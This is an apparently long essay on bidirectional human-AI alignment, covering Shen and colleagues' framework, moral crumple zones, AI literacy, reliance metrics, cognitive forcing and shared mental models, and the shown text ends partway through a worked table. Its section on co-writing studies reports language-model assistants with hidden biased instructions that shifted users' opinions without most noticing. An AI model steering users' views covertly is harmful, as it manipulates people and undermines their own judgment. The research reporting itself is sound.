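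Some changes of goal are improvements, such as her decision to rank repeated complaints higher after she saw three about missed medication on one ward. The difference seems to be that she could explain and defend that decision, but would probably be embarrassed to learn how she came to count closed letters. This test is imprecise, and formal models of changing preferences are attempts to improve on it.

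### Where the framework's categories belong

Shen and colleagues don't sort their categories this way, but most of them fit under one or two of the five meanings.

| Category in the framework | Kind of adjustment |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, training courses, explanations | Understanding |
| Trust and reliance; updating mental models and expectations | Understanding and trust |
| AI as assistant, partner or tutor | Learning to work with it |
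| Ethical concerns and auditing | Understanding, then usually a change to the AI or to the rules for using it |
| Regulation, oversight, responsible-AI checklists | Institutions |
| Effects on decisions, creativity, jobs and social norms | Any of the five, or none |

None of the categories is a recommendation that people change their goals to suit an AI. The last row describes what happens to people, whether or not anyone approves of it. The category for trust even includes "selective AI adoption", the criteria by which people accept or reject a technology, so someone who carefully evaluates an AI tool and rejects it counts as aligned.

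In the 2024 text, Shen and colleagues list efforts to regulate AI, to "re-calibrate societal acceptance" and to "manage potential backlash" among society's reactions to it. The last phrase is less reassuring, because backlash is sometimes justified. If patients object to a machine sorting their letters, the hospital can put a nurse in charge of the ranking or print a leaflet about how modern the system is. The leaflet may well reduce the backlash for less money, even though the machine would still rank the letters. The main text of the 2025 version drops the phrase about backlash, and Shen and colleagues now write about tracking how acceptance changes.

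### Drawing out people's values

The 2024 plan for interfaces that draw out people's values is the hardest item to classify. Shen and colleagues place it under aligning humans to AI, although it produces information for aligning the AI. The item also includes systems that track people's behavior, infer their unstated values and check those inferences in real time.

The placement is probably due to the framework sorting research in two ways at once. By definition, the directions differ in which side changes. But Shen and colleagues also introduce aligning AI to humans as the AI-centred direction, with approaches for AI developers, and aligning humans to AI as the human-centred one, with guidance for HCI researchers and user experience designers. The two ways of sorting usually agree, but designing an interface that draws out values is an exception. It is HCI work, so it falls under aligning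 humans to AI even though the AI is what changes.

One test of which side is being aligned is to imagine that the person forgets the whole session overnight. If the administrator spent ten minutes explaining that letters about chest pain should come before letters about parking, and the assistant stored this, it will still rank the letters properly in the morning. The benefit is lost if she spent those minutes learning that the assistant misreads scans. Eliciting values therefore counts as aligning AI to humans, as does most auditing, since an auditor can forget about a fault once the supplier has fixed it.

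The test isn't perfect, because people sometimes work out what they want only when somebody asks. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study revised their criteria while grading, and an interface that draws out users' values could have the same effect. But in both cases people are learning about themselves, and it would be a stretch to call that adjusting to AI.

The 2025 text keeps the item almost word for word but no longer assigns it to a direction, which avoids the mistake without settling which direction the item belongs to. The use of "recalibrate" also changed. In 2024, users recalibrated their own trust. In the proposal for the 2026 workshop, Shen and colleagues want people to "shape, critique, and recalibrate generative AI systems in real time", which is aligning AI to humans. These problems aren't fatal to the framework, but they make a study's place in it weak evidence of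 whether people adapted to AI or AI to people.

### Who takes the blame

A more serious objection is that the phrase makes people responsible for a product's faults. The concept behind this objection comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which is about automation in general. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

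Her main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

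Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, while the automated system received the correct information. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. She describes a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person who faced possible manslaughter charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

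The framework provides some basis for this worry. In the 2024 text, Shen and colleagues say that it is important to adjust people's confidence in a system "when the AI is not aligned with humans". This is good advice for a user who can't repair the system, but it also means that the person has to adjust to a fault in the AI.

Suppose the hospital sends the administrator on a half-day course, and slide 34 mentions handwriting. A month later the assistant misreads an elderly man's letter about his breathing, she doesn't catch the error among the 200, and he dies. The inquiry finds that the hospital had trained her. A better course would only strengthen the case against her, and the supplier, which could have made the assistant flag doubtful scans, cites the slide in its defence. Calling the course "alignment" would also let the inquiry describe her as misaligned.

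If the assistant had put a red warning on that scan and she'd had a free hour to read it, much of the blame would be fair. The objection is only to relying on people to adjust in place of repairs the supplier could make. Shen and colleagues don't propose that, and their call for equal emphasis on the two directions implies the opposite.

### Does the 2025 definition solve the problem?

Shen and colleagues' best reply is their 2025 definition, in which aligning humans with AI "supports human agency". This rules out the worst reading: an administrator whose aims have drifted towards whatever the software does well has lost agency, so her change doesn't count as alignment. The other four meanings can all serve agency. People have more control over the result when they understand a system, trust it as far as it deserves and know how to work with it, and good laws can protect that control.

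However, the definition doesn't settle who answers for a fault. Giving operators agency may even increase the blame they face, because an inquiry will find it easier to condemn an operator if her employer has officially empowered her. Elish is concerned with mismatches between control and responsibility. A course in critical thinking gives the administrator more responsibility, but not the time to read the scans or the authority to overrule the ranking.

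Four of the meanings remain aims under the new wording, but three of them (understanding, trust and learning to work with AI) still allow an employer or supplier to shift blame onto the user. The fourth, changing institutions, does not, since a contract or law can make a particular party liable. It would help to add to the definition that people's adjustment counts as alignment only if they have the information, time and authority to act on what they have learned, and the supplier remains responsible for faults it could reasonably fix. This condition is longer than "supports human agency", but it would have protected the administrator.

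The 2026 wording, in which people "evolve alongside" AI systems, is a small step back because it doesn't distinguish changes in what people want from changes in what they know. The same sentence calls for critical engagement, which offers some protection if people notice when an AI is changing their minds, but experiments on writing assistants suggest that they often don't.

### Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

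Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for one of the assisted groups and bad for the other.

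A separate panel of 500 people then judged each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and participants with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. The usual way to express such a shift is Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ:

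d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

Haste played a part in this, since paid participants want to finish and the quickest writers moved furthest. But laziness may not explain all of it, because people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still moved by d = 0.34, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

Their opinions also shifted, but by less than half as much. In a survey after the task, 35% of the unassisted group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant produced a similar shift in the other direction (d = 0.19). Since the two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, writing with an AI can't by itself explain the result.

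Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced: 30% of those whose assistant argued against their own view, and only 10% of those it agreed with. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, so that people wouldn't feel committed to their answers. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and even these recollections had shifted slightly towards the assistant's side. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, in which case asking them whether the AI had changed their mind would not help much.

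The team deliberately made the bias strong. Of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, 86% supported its assigned side, and few people have entrenched views on the topic. Participants took the survey in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether the shift lasted.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) was a larger follow-up that addressed the choice of topic, with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* in Science News. Many people have firm opinions about the death penalty, so the effect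 doesn't seem to be limited to topics people care little about.

Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to half the participants each moving one step, say from neutral to mild support. If the standard deviation was about one point, as is common on such scales, d would be around 0.5, more than twice the 2023 figure. This comparison is rough, and the half-point figure comes from a news summary.

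The finding most relevant to the framework is that warnings failed. The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias, either before or after they wrote, and neither warning prevented the shift in their attitudes, as Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. A warning is about the simplest way to align humans to AI, since it corrects the user's mental model in a sentence. Because accurate information about the system wasn't enough here, the natural remedy is to change the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the opinions built into such systems need closer monitoring and more careful engineering.

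It is less clear why this happens. The suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did, so the content of the arguments can't fully explain the effect. According to Digital Watch, the researchers' explanation is that people who write a biased view themselves come to believe it. But Particle.news says that opinions shifted even when participants didn't accept the suggested text. Both accounts could be true if people reject the wording but keep the idea. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examined how people compose with an opinionated assistant, supports this reading. Its participants moved from retrieving ideas from their own memory to evaluating and elaborating on what the AI offered, which people can do without accepting any of its text.

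Longer suggestions may have more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-by-word suggestions, cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions changed the opinions users expressed more than shorter ones did. This is a concern for tools that write whole drafts, although people who ask for a draft often tell the tool which side to take.

These experiments show that an AI can change what its users think without their noticing. They don't show that anybody's deeper values changed, and the researchers chose the bias. An ordinary product may be biased by accident, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, but its bias and its effect on each user are probably weaker than in the experiments. Small shifts could still matter if millions of people use the same model, because their opinions would all move in the same direction.

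AI can also change how others see a writer without changing her own views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how AI help alters readers' perceptions of writers and their opinions. For instance, if a frightened patient polishes a complaint with a chatbot, the administrator who reads it may think the patient is calm. This is a good reason to be careful about using AI-assisted text as evidence of what people want, but no one in this example has adopted an AI's goals.

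Shen and colleagues recognise that AI influences people's values. One of their suggestions is to forecast how values will change and prepare AI systems to adapt. This would make sense for changes that people arrive at themselves, but if the AI caused the change, it would only be adapting to its own influence, like the traffic system that nudges its users. This would still count as progress if alignment were measured only by how closely people and AI agree. By that measure, the participants whom the assistants persuaded were better aligned after writing than before.

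## AI literacy and the critical checking of AI outputs

A biased writing assistant can lead its users to agree with it, so agreement is a poor measure of how well someone has adjusted to an AI. Researchers have two better measures, AI literacy (what people know about AI and can do with it) and appropriate reliance (whether they follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong). Shen and colleagues put literacy under education and reliance under critical thinking. This separation is sensible because someone can know a lot about AI and still accept its mistakes.

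### Seventeen competencies

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They read 150 documents, including research papers, university syllabuses and opinion polls, to find what experts think non-technical people should know about AI and what those people get wrong. They grouped the resulting 17 competencies under five questions. Because there was little research on teaching AI to non-specialists at the time, they presented this list as a starting point for discussion.

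| Question | Competencies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | 4 | Telling which products use AI; distinguishing AI for one domain from AI that rivals people in many |
| What can AI do? | 2 | Knowing which problems AI handles well or badly, and deciding when to use it |
| How does AI work? | 9 | Knowing the steps of machine learning, the part people play in it, and how training data affect results |
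| How should AI be used? | 1 | Describing different views on privacy, jobs, bias and accountability |
| How do people perceive AI? | 1 | Understanding that people program AI systems |

None of the 17 competencies requires programming, which Long and Magerko consider an unnecessary barrier for most users. More than half are about how AI works, because people who don't understand it tend to invent "folk theories" that guide how they use it. Long and Magerko also warn against the Eliza effect, in which a simple technique produces such impressive behaviour that people think the system is far more intelligent than it is.

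This is a good syllabus for a citizen, but it is less useful for checking an AI's work. The hospital administrator could master nearly all of it and still not know that her assistant misreads handwriting. The most relevant competency is knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses, and that knowledge goes out of date. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction. A course that still taught this in 2026 would give people a poor idea of what a language model can write.

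### Asking people and testing them

Researchers need more than a list of competencies to measure someone's AI literacy. They can ask the person to rate herself or give her questions with right and wrong answers.

A self-report questionnaire might ask the administrator how far she agrees that she can recognise when an AI is likely to be wrong. It takes five minutes and works in any profession, but it relies on her judging her own ability accurately. If she has never seen the assistant make a mistake, she may give herself the highest score. A test might instead ask her which of four letters the assistant is most likely to rank wrongly. This doesn't depend on her opinion of herself, but she could pass the test and still accept a bad ranking the next day, when she has 200 letters to get through. Finding out whether she checks the AI's work requires observing her on the job.

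People's questionnaire answers can differ considerably from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured trust and reliance, not literacy, and found that people who said they were willing to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often. But the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers explained about 18% of the variation in what they did. Such a gap makes sense because, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option.

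### Two ratios for reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having a person decide twice. She makes up her mind alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. They ignore cases in which her first answer matches the advice, since nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases give two ratios:

switching ratio = (cases where she moves to the AI's right answer) / (cases where she was wrong and the AI was right)

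holding ratio = (cases where she keeps her right answer) / (cases where she was right and the AI was wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

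Suppose the administrator and her assistant each decide which of the 200 complaints need a reply today. Both are right about 120, only the assistant is right about 40, only she is right about 20, and both are wrong about 20. Alone, she would get 140 right and the assistant would get 160. After seeing its advice, she switches to its answer on 30 of the 40 complaints that only it got right. Her final score then depends on how often she keeps her own answer on the 20 that only she got right.

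| First answers | Letters | Right at the end if she holds in 8 of 20 | Right at the end if she holds in 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the assistant right | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Only she right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 158 | 166 |

With a holding ratio of 0.4, she gets 158 letters right, which is 18 more than she would alone but two fewer than the assistant. With a ratio of 0.8, she gets 166, more than either she or the assistant would alone. She loses 10 letters by failing to switch, so she has to hold firm in at least 11 of the 20 to beat the assistant.

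Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so a total of 158 fails and 166 passes. That standard is reasonable if the hospital could let the assistant sort the letters unsupervised, but too strict if the law or the hospital's rules require a person to decide, because 158 is then a big improvement on 140. The total also counts all mistakes equally, although answering a parking complaint a day early does almost no harm and leaving a letter about chest pain until Monday could be fatal.

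Asking people to decide before they see any advice is useful in an experiment but rare at work, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. The administrator, for example, sees the letters already ranked. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it, so the experiment could make them look better at rejecting wrong advice, and worse at accepting correct advice, than they would be at work.

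### More correct answers from less checking

Suppose the administrator stops checking and accepts all of the assistant's answers. Her score rises from 158 to 160. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude her work had improved, although she had stopped contributing anything.

This is why Schoeffer and colleagues insist on measuring reliance and decision quality separately. In their example, an AI gives ten recommendations, and seven are right. A person who follows all ten gets seven right, and one who rejects all ten gets three. Someone who follows seven could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven. So how often people follow an AI is weak evidence of how well they judge it, and their accuracy doesn't show whether they judged it at all. An explanation or training course can raise accuracy just by making people agree with a good AI more often.

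### How people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Hedges' g, like Cohen's d, measures differences in standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below whichever was better.

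The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were only 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%.

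Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but whether a person improves on an AI's work also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the supplier improves the assistant until it gets 192 of the 200 letters right, while the administrator still gets 140. Only the assistant is right about 56 letters, and only she is right about 4. Even if she keeps her own answer in all 4, she has to switch to the assistant's answer in at least 53 of the 56 to do better than the assistant alone. A better AI leaves its user fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject, even before its work gets too hard for her to check.

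Choosing among options produced a loss (g = −0.27), while creating things such as texts or images produced a gain (g = 0.19) that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two was statistically significant. About 85% of the results came from choices, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and could easily be due to chance. The administrator divides the work similarly when she reads the thirty scans herself and leaves the typed letters to the assistant. This spares her from second-guessing the assistant on letters it reads well, so it is a pity that researchers have rarely tested it.

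Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence helped. Neither made a significant difference, and they recommend that researchers focus less on these features. Some explanations may still be useful, because the experiments varied enormously and bad explanations may have cancelled out good ones. The experiments also predate most of today's AI systems. But explanations are the standard remedy for blind trust, and if they generally helped, the average would probably have shown an effect.

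### Explanations mostly increase agreement

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on the hotel reviews. They paid 200 people to judge whether 16 reviews were genuine or fake, with a bonus for each right answer. Participants then saw a classifier's prediction and could change their answer. Half of them also saw words highlighted in colours that showed how strongly each word had pushed the classifier towards "fake" or "genuine". The classifier was usually 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

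The highlighting raised the switching ratio from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The holding ratio fell only slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues see this as good news, since people accepted more correct advice without accepting much more that was wrong. But the gain in accuracy was modest. People judging alone were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and 56.3% of the time with the advice and highlighting. The results for confidence are confusing. Schemmer and colleagues write that explanations made people more confident in their answers, but the averages show a smaller increase with explanations (0.06 points on a seven-point scale) than without them (0.19).

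Other explanations have made people worse at rejecting bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two ratios to compare explanations that cite similar examples with explanations that point to features of the case. Explanations with examples led to a higher switching ratio than explanations with features alone, but a lower holding ratio than no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, and the fall in holding could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to almost 25%. Examples therefore seem to persuade people whether or not the advice is good.

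*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is the clearest case of the accuracy trap. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overruled it about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because explanations changed how often people followed the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

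Explanations persuade partly because the AI generates them too, and they can be as fluent as its answers. The underlying evidence may have a different effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look for evidence. Still, it is another reason to show the administrator the scanned letter itself.

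### Making people think first

If explanations persuade people because people read them passively, a designer could add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they get the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these. One made people click a button to see the AI's suggestion, another made them decide before they saw it, and another made them wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image.

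Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The AI was a simulation that failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals, a mistake that anyone who looked carefully at the picture could have caught. Some participants got no help, and others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence.

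| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Best ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient and replacement | | 30% | 26% |

Forcing people to think changed how they checked the AI's output more than how much they trusted it. When the AI was wrong, they spotted the right ingredient more than three times as often and copied its wrong ingredient less often. The difference in how often they copied the complete wrong suggestion was not significant. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.91 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, which was also not a significant change.

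Unfortunately, having to think first didn't improve people's overall results. The AI's suggestions were wrong for only a quarter of the meals, and the published averages imply that people who had to think first did slightly worse on the rest. They found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. I calculated these two figures from separately estimated averages, so they are only approximate. People who copied the AI every time would have found the right ingredient in 75% of all meals, far above any group's score.

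A short delay only partly undoes the harm of wrong advice. Even with forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people with no AI, who found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals.

At the hospital, a 30-second wait for each of 200 letters would add 100 minutes to the administrator's morning. If she had to decide before seeing the ranking, she would have to read every letter herself. She would soon ask for the old version back. The hospital could sensibly use forcing for a few letters where a mistake matters and the assistant is weak, such as scanned letters near the bottom of the list. She would read each of those letters and decide on it before seeing the assistant's rank.

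### When people say they check

In experiments like these, people do a paid task for a quarter of an hour. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 real tasks they had done at work with generative AI. For each task, people reported whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made that thinking take more or less effort.

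People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more of it and tended to find it more effortful, particularly when evaluating and applying the AI's answers. Workers also said they spent less time gathering information and writing, and more time verifying facts, fitting the AI's answers to their needs and overseeing the work.

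The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless, because it measured both at the same time. Someone may trust the AI more because she uses it for things it does well, in which case checking less would be quite reasonable. Lee and colleagues also rightly note that using an AI's text unedited doesn't prove carelessness, because a person may have read it critically and found nothing to change. The opposite problem is harder to solve, because the survey depends on people noticing their own thinking, and someone who accepted a wrong answer without thinking may not remember doing so.

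Some of the workers didn't check the AI's answers because they didn't think to. Others had no time, didn't see checking as part of their job, or didn't know enough about the subject to improve the answer. A course in AI literacy can fix the first problem. The other problems require more time, a different job description, or a colleague who knows the subject.

Lee and colleagues also recall Lisanne Bainbridge's warning, made decades earlier, that when a machine does the routine cases and leaves people the exceptions, people lose the practice that would help them with the exceptions. An administrator who hasn't sorted a letter herself for a year may miss the apologetic one about chest pain that she would once have spotted. In the earlier example, there would then be fewer than 20 letters where only she is right. Her holding ratio could stay the same even though she contributed less.

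### What a literacy course would have to change

Educators and lawmakers have put a lot of faith in AI literacy training. *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (Shen, 2025) treats this training as the human side of alignment in schools. It recommends that teachers and students learn to interpret, critique and guide AI systems, with further training as the systems change. It also calls for people to review consequential decisions such as grades and disciplinary action. These proposals are sensible, but they are not evidence that training makes teachers better at spotting a wrong grade.

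The European Union went further and wrote AI literacy into law. As passed in 2024, Article 4 of its AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. These organisations had to consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people they would use the system on, so a hospital would have had to consider its patients as well as its administrators. But the article set no test of whether the measures worked. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an employer's current duty depends on the amended text.

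A hospital could test whether its course worked by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the staff. Everyone would then sort the same 200 letters, which nurses had already judged, and the hospital would compare the two ratios. A questionnaire alone could mislead, since a pleasant half-day might leave people feeling much more competent without changing what they do.

Measuring only whether people reject bad advice would also mislead. Suppose the course consists mainly of alarming stories about AI mistakes. Afterwards, the administrator keeps her own answer in 12 of the 20 letters where only she is right, up from 8. But she has also become suspicious of good advice, and switches in only 22 of the 40 letters where she should, down from 30. Although she overrules the assistant more often, she now gets 154 letters right, four fewer than before the course, which leaves patients worse off.

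A more specific course could raise one ratio without lowering the other. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which people can't predict, from systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. Misread handwriting is a systematic error. Suppose that 12 of the 20 letters where only the administrator is right are scans, and that none of the 40 where only the assistant is right are. Once she knows about the fault, she trusts her own reading of all 12 scans. If she also keeps her own answer on half of the other 8, she gets 16 of the 20 right and 166 letters right overall, more than she or the assistant would alone.

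The most useful thing she could learn may be a single fault in one product, which no general course would cover. The hospital can teach her about it only if a nurse has found it or the supplier has disclosed it.

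## Shared mental models and mutual theory of mind

Knowing that the assistant misreads handwriting helps the administrator only while that remains true. If the supplier installs a new version overnight, she may spend the morning rereading scans that the assistant now reads well, while trusting typed letters that it now gets wrong. Psychologists have found the same problem in human teams, which coordinate well when each member has an accurate idea of what the others know and will do, and badly when one member changes without telling the rest.

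### What teammates know in common

A shared mental model is overlapping knowledge of the task, roles and partners that lets team members predict one another's actions. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain how expert crews coordinate under pressure with little talking. They distinguished knowledge of the equipment, the task and the team. A nurse who hands over a clamp before the surgeon asks for it knows how the clamp works, what comes next in the operation, and that this surgeon likes to have it early.

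Teammates don't all have to know the same things. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a companion idea, transactive memory, which is a group's shared understanding of who knows what. A software developer doesn't need to understand the payment system if she knows which colleague does. Groups often fail at this because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect facts that only one member has.

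Researchers often measure how much team members' mental models overlap by giving each member the same list of concepts and asking how closely each pair is related. With five concepts, for example, they correlate one person's ratings of the ten pairs with another's. A high correlation shows agreement but not accuracy, since two clerks who both wrongly believe that patients who write in capitals are the most ill would have highly correlated ratings. Researchers may therefore also compare each person's ratings with an expert's.

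Studies of human teams have linked better shared mental models to better performance, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review. The review concludes that it is unclear how the concept changes when one member is an AI, how such models form, and how to quantify them.

### What a person can share with a language model

An AI assistant is both equipment and teammate, so the administrator's knowledge of the tool is also her knowledge of her teammate. The rating method also works poorly. A language model will rate how closely "chest pain" and "reply today" are related, but its ratings may not match how it sorts letters, just as models' stated values don't always match their actions.

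A more workable definition is based on prediction. The administrator and the assistant share a model to the extent that she can predict what it will do with a letter, and it does its part in a way that fits what she will do next. The hospital could test this without settling what the assistant knows. It could show her twenty letters and ask which ones the assistant will get wrong, and it could check whether the assistant flags the letters she would want to read herself.

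The assistant's picture of the administrator may be only text, such as a memory file, the hospital's standing instructions or the current conversation. She can open the file and correct it, an advantage over a human colleague's picture of her. But people know a lot about human colleagues before working with them. Chen and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the reputations, role expectations and accountability that help people interpret a colleague's mistakes. If a new nurse ranks a letter oddly, the administrator can ask the nurse's previous ward about her.

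*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Barcelona workshop on bidirectional alignment, proposes a more ambitious kind of sharing. An analyst and an AI would set out their reasoning under the same headings, such as purpose, assumptions, evidence and implications, and the analyst would respond to a particular part of it. For example, the administrator could tell the assistant, "You are assuming that a calm letter means a minor problem." That is much more informative than a thumbs-down, but it helps only if the assumptions the AI lists are the ones that shaped its ranking. The paper presents a design and does not report an experiment.

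### How people learn where an AI fails

Experiments have focused on one part of a person's mental model, which is their belief about when the AI is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They paid online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

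These payments make accepting worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the gains and losses cancel out (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The objects' true labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

On average they learned, though not always quickly. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then forgot about the red ones, and finally worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds.

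Some faults were much easier to learn than others:

- Teams did better when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two.
- Teams generally did worse when the workers saw more features of each object, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
- Workers still improved when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, although the noise slowed them down.
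- When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore form human-AI teams that perform differently. The handwriting fault is easy to catch because one visible feature shows which letters to check.

The last finding may partly reflect the payments. With errors on both sides of the line, accepting Marvin's verdict on an ordinary object earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), instead of 4. A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would still regularly lose 16 cents, and would probably take the losses as evidence that she was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam. Some of them may have been honest workers who never found the pattern, so the results may overstate how well people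 learn.

In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played an online game with an AI partner, and those who won more often estimated its abilities more accurately. Knowing the partner's abilities may have helped them win, or paying more attention may have improved both their play and their estimates. The study also concluded that people need to analyse how the particular system behaves, because understanding the underlying technology isn't enough.

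### When a better AI makes a worse team

Suppose the hospital receives 200 complaints, 40 of them handwritten, and the assistant has to decide which ones need a reply today. The old version is wrong about all the handwritten letters and right about all the typed ones. The administrator knows this, so they read every handwritten letter and correct the assistant's decision. The supplier then installs a version that makes half as many errors.

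| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters wrong | 40 | 8 |
| Typed letters wrong | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 90% |
| Errors the administrator corrects | 40 | 8 |
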